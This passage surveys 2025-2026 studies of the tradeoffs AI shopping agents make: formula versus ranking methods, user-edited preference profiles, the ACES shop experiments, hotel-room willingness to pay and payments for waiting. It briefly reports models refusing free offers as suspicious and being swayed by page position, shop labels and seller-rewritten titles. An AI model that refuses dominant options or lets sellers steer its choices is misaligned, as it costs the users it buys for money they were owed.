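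The researchers tried both methods on two flight searches, a search for headphones and a set of university exam timetables. For each task, someone experienced with it described what they wanted and ranked the best 11 to 16 options. LISTEN-U did especially well when a weighted sum could easily pick out these options, and could do poorly otherwise. LISTEN-T was steadier across the four tasks. Both methods tended to beat asking the model to rank everything at once.

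The researchers measured how well a weighted sum suited each task by generating 10,000 random sets of weights and counting how often the top-scoring option was on the expert's list.

| Task | Options | On the expert's list | Random weights pick a listed option | A random pick is a listed option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam timetables | 4,938 | 11 | 0.15% | 0.2% |
| Flights, Chicago to New York | 903 | 16 | 0.25% | 1.8% |
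| Headphones | 77 | 15 | 5.5% | 19.5% |
| Flights, Ithaca to Reston | 216 | 12 | 33.6% | 5.6% |

This is a rough measure. The random weights could be negative, so about half of them favored expensive flights, and in three of the four tasks they did worse than picking an option at random. Sensible weights might work even when the figure is low.

A second experiment with the headphones is more convincing. The original description included a strict budget and required features, which a weighted sum can't represent. For example, a laptop at $1,201 scores only slightly lower than one at $1,199, even if the buyer's limit is $1,200. When the researchers removed these requirements, the share of random weights that picked a listed option rose from 5.5% to 24.4%. LISTEN-U did much better, while LISTEN-T did about the same. An agent that used a formula could handle most such cases by removing the options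 that break a firm limit and scoring the rest.

LISTEN-U may also repeat an old mistake. The code rescales each attribute using the options available, but the published description of the method doesn't mention telling the model what the ranges are. One very expensive laptop in the shop could then change the implied value of an hour of battery life, as it did when the analyst stretched her price scale. The agent could avoid this by writing the formula in dollars:

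score = 48 × hours − 267 × kilograms − price.

This puts B $64 ahead of A and $272 ahead of C, whatever else is on sale.

Even when a formula scores the options, a persuasive seller could influence the weights in LISTEN-U, because the model reads the leading option's description before revising them. The code will also apply a weight that is wrong. Jovine and colleagues gave the descriptions of what the expert wanted to four other people, and many of their top choices weren't on the expert's list. If people can't tell from a paragraph what somebody wants, a model's first weights will often need correcting.

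These results are specific to Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, neither of which was a leading model even in 2025. A stronger model would probably pick better from a batch of 32, but it would also write better weights, so it isn't obvious which method would gain more. For a buyer like the translator, who has already stated amounts and wants the same ones used throughout, the formula has the advantage of being readable.

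### Letting the user correct the weights

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested whether people can improve a model's estimate of their preferences by editing that estimate. Their system first has a language model list reasons for choosing one option over another, then condenses these into about ten named dimensions, which for films included emotional depth and humor. As a person makes choices, the system estimates how much they care about each dimension and describes the estimates in ordinary language.

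About 450 people each made 20 choices between films, and another 450 or so each made 20 choices about moral dilemmas. In some versions, participants saw three inferences after each choice, for example that they love emotional films. Some could only keep or remove each inference, and others could change it on a five-step scale from wanting to skip such films to loving them.

Even without editing, the named dimensions improved predictions of people's other choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with the same number of random dimensions. The table shows how much the editing added.

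| | Keep or remove | Change on a scale |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | +4.5 points | +2.3 points |
| Films | −0.7 points (not significant) | +2.6 points |

Editing helped most after only a few choices, when the system had little other information. That is promising for laptops because people rarely buy them.

In every version, participants preferred the profiles that took their edits into account, including the film version, where the edits didn't improve the predictions. So a buyer's satisfaction with a list of inferred preferences isn't good evidence that the list is right. People may like a flattering description of their taste in films, or may like having been consulted. An agent should test an edited profile against further choices, as the analyst did with the translator's $48.

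The edits also concerned how much people liked something and did not mention what they would give up for it. A shopping agent could more usefully tell the translator, "You would pay about $48 for another hour of battery life." He could then change the number and immediately see whether B was still the best choice.

### Newer models

Companies have since replaced every model that Cherep and colleagues tested, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They have also replaced GPT-4o, which both Plunkett and colleagues and Buecheler and colleagues used. No one seems to have published a rerun of ABxLab on models from late 2026.

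The study closest to this question is *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, September 2026), in which 12 models chose between standard and premium versions of 100 products. The models included GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Pro and several small open models. The researchers varied the price, the quality and a short description of the situation, such as whether the buyer was replacing something worn out or considering an upgrade.

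The choices were orderly in some respects. For the ten models whose probabilities the researchers could examine, doubling the premium product's relative price lowered the probability of choosing it by 15 percentage points, and doubling its relative quality raised that probability by 44 points. But on average, the models also chose the premium product more than twice as often when the account suggested pleasure as when it suggested practicality.

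Much of this may be reasonable, since a buyer who mentions wanting a treat has revealed a preference that a good agent should consider. The payment method is a clearer test. In one comparison, the buyer paid with either a gift card or a checking account and kept any unspent balance, so saving a dollar was worth the same either way. Paying by gift card still raised the share of premium choices by 36%. People make the same mistake, but an agent that is supposed to apply someone's stated tradeoffs should not. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effects of context.

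None of these buyers had stated a rate of exchange. A stated rate might have overridden the effect of context. To test this for shopping, researchers could give a current agent the translator's two dollar figures, raise the price of B in small steps, and check that the agent switches to A at $1,164, with the pages in either order and with or without a gift card. Nobody seems to have published such a test. A model that writes out the calculation or runs it as code should pass easily, but one that only reads the pages and picks a laptop might not.

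## What shopping agents trade off when told little, 2025 to 2026

A buyer who asks an agent for "a good laptop under $1,500" leaves the agent to apply its own default tradeoffs. Even buying the cheapest laptop makes a tradeoff, because it treats laptop B's longer battery life and lower weight as worth less than the extra $320. Researchers can measure these defaults the same way they measure a buyer's preferences, by fitting a logit model to the agent's choices.

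### Eight products and no instructions

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a simulated shop called ACES that shows an agent a page of eight products in two rows of four. The listings come from Amazon and cover eight kinds of product, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The researchers told the agent that the user had no particular requirements and that it should judge "what would work well for a typical person". The agent looked at a screenshot of the page, explained its reasoning and put one product in the cart.

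The main tests in the October 2025 version of the study used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning. In one experiment, each model saw the same eight products 1,000 times, with only their positions on the page changed. Claude bought the Fitbit Inspire watch in 45% of trials, and the other two models bought it in about 25%. An agent that applied fixed tradeoffs would have bought the same watch every time, unless several were tied, so position or chance must have decided many of these purchases. The models also differed in their judgments of what suits a typical person, and they never bought some brands of stapler.

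### Tests with one right answer

Allouah and colleagues also made pages on which all eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. That listing dominates the others, so the agent should choose it whatever the user's tradeoffs are. An agent that picked at random would fail 87.5% of the time. The table shows how often five of the models failed.

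| | One listing 1% cheaper | One listing 10% cheaper | One rating 0.1 stars higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Sometimes the model missed the price difference. In other cases it detected the difference but favored the "standard" price or treated the lower one as a possible error. A 1% discount gives little reason for suspicion, although an unusually cheap laptop in a real shop may be a fake.

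The same models did much better when the user asked for something specific. When only one product matched the requested budget, color or brand, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never failed, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed only on color, in 3.8% of trials. All these models are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But a test with one right answer can't show whether an agent's tradeoffs are reasonable when each product is better in some way.

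### What a tenth of a star is worth

To estimate the tradeoffs, the researchers generated 500 pages for each kind of product and randomly changed the prices, ratings, numbers of reviews, positions and labels. They then fitted a logit model in which a product's score includes

β₁ ln(price) + β₂ × rating + β₃ ln(number of reviews),

along with terms for its position, its labels and the product itself. These are some of the estimates:

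| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of price | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Rating, per star | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| Logarithm of number of reviews | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the price, it gives willingness to pay as a percentage instead of a fixed number of dollars. For Claude, an extra 0.1 stars adds 0.1 × 4.913 = 0.4913 to the score. Multiplying the price by λ subtracts 1.623 × ln λ. The two changes cancel when

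ln λ = 0.4913 / 1.623 = 0.303, so λ = e^0.303 ≈ 1.35.

Claude's choices therefore imply that 0.1 more stars is worth a 35% higher price. The same calculation gives 67% for GPT-4.1 and 28% for Gemini. On a $1,100 laptop, these premiums would be about $389, $740 and $307, though ACES didn't sell laptops, so the percentages might differ for them. A buyer who switched from Gemini to GPT-4.1 could more than double the premium their agent accepts by default, without knowing that the agent had a default.

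It is unclear whether these premiums are too high, because a better rating may be a sign of fewer defects and the study had no human shoppers to compare with. Still, GPT-4.1's figure means paying about $13 more for a $20 lamp because its rating is 4.5 instead of 4.4, which few people would do if the choice were described that way. But when only price changed, a 1% rise reduced the sales of a rarely chosen product by about 1.6% to 2.2%, which Allouah and colleagues describe as broadly similar to estimates for human shoppers.

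The formula summarizes choices from pages where many attributes varied, and it predicts badly when only one does. It implies that Claude would pick a listing with a 1% discount about 13% of the time from among eight otherwise identical listings, but Claude picked it 99.5% of the time. A small price difference seems to matter much more when nothing else differs. The 35% premium is therefore an average over pages where many attributes varied, and the agent may not apply it to any particular pair of products.

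### Positions, labels and titles

Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset a price increase of 113% for Claude, 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini. GPT-4.1 also favored the first column, while Claude favored the middle two. Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference to Claude or GPT-4.1. A product's position still mattered when the models were given a plain text list instead of a web page.

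An "Overall Pick" label offset a price increase of 92% with Claude, 65% with GPT-4.1 and 138% with Gemini. A seller would have had to cut the price by 8% to 14% to offset a "Sponsored" label. A buyer might well agree with both responses, because a shop's recommendation can be informative and an advertisement usually isn't. But a 138% premium gives the shop a lot of influence over a buyer who said nothing about wanting its advice.

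Sellers can influence the choice too. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the title of one product in each category, using only the product's real features. For a leather desk pad, the new title added the word "Large" and moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" closer to the front. The pad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points, although the pad itself was the same. Most rewrites had a smaller effect. In 75% of the combinations of product and model, the change wasn't statistically significant, and the average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 points.

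### One instruction or one update

A short instruction can greatly change the models' default tradeoffs. In a separate run, the researchers told the models to ignore position and prioritize price. The table shows how much more the models would pay for an extra 0.1 stars with and without this instruction, as implied by the published coefficients.

| | No stated preference | Prioritize price |
|---|---|---|
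| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% | 2% |

This looks less extreme than the behavior of Cherep and colleagues' agents, which mostly followed the one preference in the user's profile. Here, ratings still had some effect on the agent's choices. But neither version of the agent suits a user who would pay 15% more for the better-rated product.

Defaults can also change when the user does nothing. During the study, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The products on sale stayed the same, but the model's most frequent choices of office lamp and toilet paper changed to different brands, and the Fitbit Versa's share fell by 25.1 percentage points. The model also went from slightly favoring the bottom row of the page to favoring the top row.

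A later poster of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, includes Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. The general pattern is the same. The models tend to choose cheaper and better-rated products, labels affect their choices, and the positions they choose most often differ by model. The poster gives no coefficients for these models, so it doesn't show whether the premium for a tenth of a star has become more reasonable.

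### What models would pay for a hotel room

ACES had no human figures for comparison, but human figures exist for hotel rooms. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) used the room features from a 2015 study of what guests would pay for at a Hong Kong hotel. They gave each model 240 pairs of rooms, priced from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night (HK$100 is about US$13), and asked it to choose for a user without giving it any information about that user. The table shows willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars, estimated from the choices with a logit model.

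| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Guests in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor view instead of city view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Free use of a smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

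Gemini, the newest of the three models, was closest to the guests on most features. But all three valued club access well above the view, whereas the guests did the opposite. Suppose two rooms are identical except that one has a harbor view and the other has club access and costs HK$400 more. Gemini values club access HK$585 more than the view, so it chooses the more expensive room. If it were booking for a guest whose valuations matched the 2015 averages, the guest would pay HK$400 more for a room worth HK$334 less to them, a total loss of HK$734.

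Reusens and colleagues use the human figures as a reference point, not as correct answers. That seems right, because the figures come from a single hotel about ten years earlier, and a model that matched them would still be wrong for many guests. The models' own figures changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two rooms. GPT-4o's value for the view rose from HK$116 to HK$365, Llama's fell from HK$511 to HK$193, and Gemini's fell only from HK$264 to HK$241. Smaller models often picked the first room whatever it offered, or seemed to prefer higher prices, so the researchers left them out of the results.

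Part of the gap between models and guests may come from how the prompt described the rooms. It mentioned that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails but described the view in only a few words. When the researchers removed the details about the club, its value fell by nearly half for every model. When they added a passage about sunsets and famous people's boats, the value of the view almost doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two. Some of this effect is reasonable, since breakfast is worth money and a guest may not know that a club includes it. But any hotel can add two sentences about a sunset, and a buyer who hasn't said how much the view is worth has no figure to check their effect against.

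### A student, a business traveler and three earlier bookings

Agents usually know something about the user, so the researchers added a short user description. When it described a student traveling "as budget-friendly as possible", Gemini always took the cheapest room, and the other two models did so in more than 95% of cases. A real student might pay HK$50 more for a refundable booking, particularly if their plans were uncertain, but a model that always takes the cheapest room no longer trades price against other attributes.

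The other user was on a business trip, with a company that was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be comfortable. Gemini's apparent willingness to pay for club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562. The figure is so large because it is calculated by dividing by the price coefficient, which was close to zero. Gemini could not have spent that much, since no room cost more than HK$3,200. If the company didn't mind the cost, ignoring the price was a fair reading of the instructions. But most employers who say they will pay for everything do have a limit, and the description didn't tell the agent what it was.

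Past choices also had a strong effect. When one version of the prompt included three earlier decisions in which the user had always taken the more expensive room, the value the models placed on club access rose to between 6 and 10 times its original level. Those choices are some evidence that the user doesn't care much about price, but they could also come from someone with a moderate budget who liked what those particular rooms offered. When the prompt combined these bookings with the business description, Gemini began to favor higher prices for their own sake, which no buyer would want. It had apparently treated price as a measure of comfort.

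Three cheap bookings generally had the opposite effect, lowering all three models' values for the club. A single cheap booking lowered Gemini's and Llama's values but raised most of GPT-4o's, so a user can't assume that showing an agent one purchase will move its values in the right direction.

### The price of waiting

Many purchases also involve time and effort. A buyer may save money by waiting longer for a delivery or collecting a laptop from a shop across town. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, asked six models to accept or refuse similar offers on a user's behalf. The offers paid the user between €0.10 and €1,000 to wait for an appointment, walk to a new location, wait for food while hungry, or take a painful but harmless electric shock. The table shows the payment at which each model accepted half the time.

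| | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Wait 60 minutes for food | Shock at 50% of pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

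If these prices carried over to shopping, four of the six models would have the buyer walk 5 km to save €5 on a laptop, while GPT-4o and Claude would not. A low price for waiting isn't absurd in the first scenario, where the user had nothing else to do that day and could wait in a room with snacks. But Llama and Gemini would accept about €1 for waits of up to five hours, which most people would surely refuse. The answers did show some order, since five of the models set a higher price for waiting while hungry than for waiting for an appointment.

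Most of the models also refused free money in at least one scenario, even though the offer required no waiting, walking or pain. Some later described such offers as suspicious. Accepting was the dominant option, as was choosing the slightly cheaper listings in ACES.

The prices depended heavily on details that shouldn't matter much. Llama required €0.96 to accept an hour's wait when the question was in English, but rejected even €1,000 when it was in Chinese. GPT-4o's price fell from €5.32 to €2.49 when the user asked in the first person. Mixtral required €31.98 if the appointment was with a doctor and €2.10 if it was with a lawyer. Someone might reasonably put a higher price on delaying a medical appointment, but the language of the request shouldn't affect the price. Asking the models to reason first didn't remove the disagreement, and it cut Mixtral's price from €7.95 to €0.55.

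Cedro and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so we don't know how much human assistants' answers would vary. Companies have since released much better models than these six. The results are mainly useful as a warning that two capable agents can put very different prices on the same hour of a user's time without mentioning it.

### When a default is good enough

Agents don't always need to ask users about their preferences. Most people don't want to discuss the value of a tenth of a star before buying a stapler. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that demand for AI agents will depend partly on how users trade off the quality of decisions against the effort they save. A default spares users the effort of answering questions and may still lead to the right product. If the best stapler for a user is worth only 50 cents more to them than the one the agent would pick by default,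 even a ten-second question may not be worth answering.

More money is at stake with laptops. Suppose half of buyers are like the translator, who loses $272 if he gets C instead of B, and half are like the surveyor, who loses $340 if she gets B instead of C. An agent that always buys C costs the average buyer $136, and one that always buys B costs $170. Asking one question, whether carrying 0.54 kg less is worth $320 and two hours of battery life, would separate the two groups. If buyers answered accurately, that half-minute question would save them an average of $136 each compared with always buying C.

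Defaults work better when people want similar things. If nine in ten buyers were like the translator, always buying B would cost the average buyer only $34. Models may also have a good deal of information about what most people want, as GPT-5.4 did in Abdel Haq and colleagues' study of life choices. Buyers who shop for themselves also don't always decide carefully.

But a default that is better for most buyers can be worse for the rest. Suppose an agent picks B or C at random in the same market, where nine in ten buyers are like the translator. The average loss is about $139. After an update, the agent learns what most people prefer and always picks B. The average loss falls to $34, but the surveyor's expected loss doubles from $170 to $340. An evaluation that reported only the average would show a clear improvement.

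The surveyor can avoid the loss by telling the agent how much she values a lighter laptop, or by shopping for herself. Whether she should delegate depends on how easily she can explain what she wants. If she knows that she would pay about $1,700 for each kilogram saved, she can tell the agent so in one sentence. If she has only a vague sense that her current laptop is too heavy, she may write "something light", and the agent has to decide how much a kilogram saved is worth.

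An agent could make this easier by stating its default along with its choice. For example, it could report that it picked B because it assumed carrying half a kilogram less was worth about $130, and that C would be better for someone who would pay more than about $420. The translator could accept this without typing anything, and the surveyor would know at once that the assumption was wrong for her.
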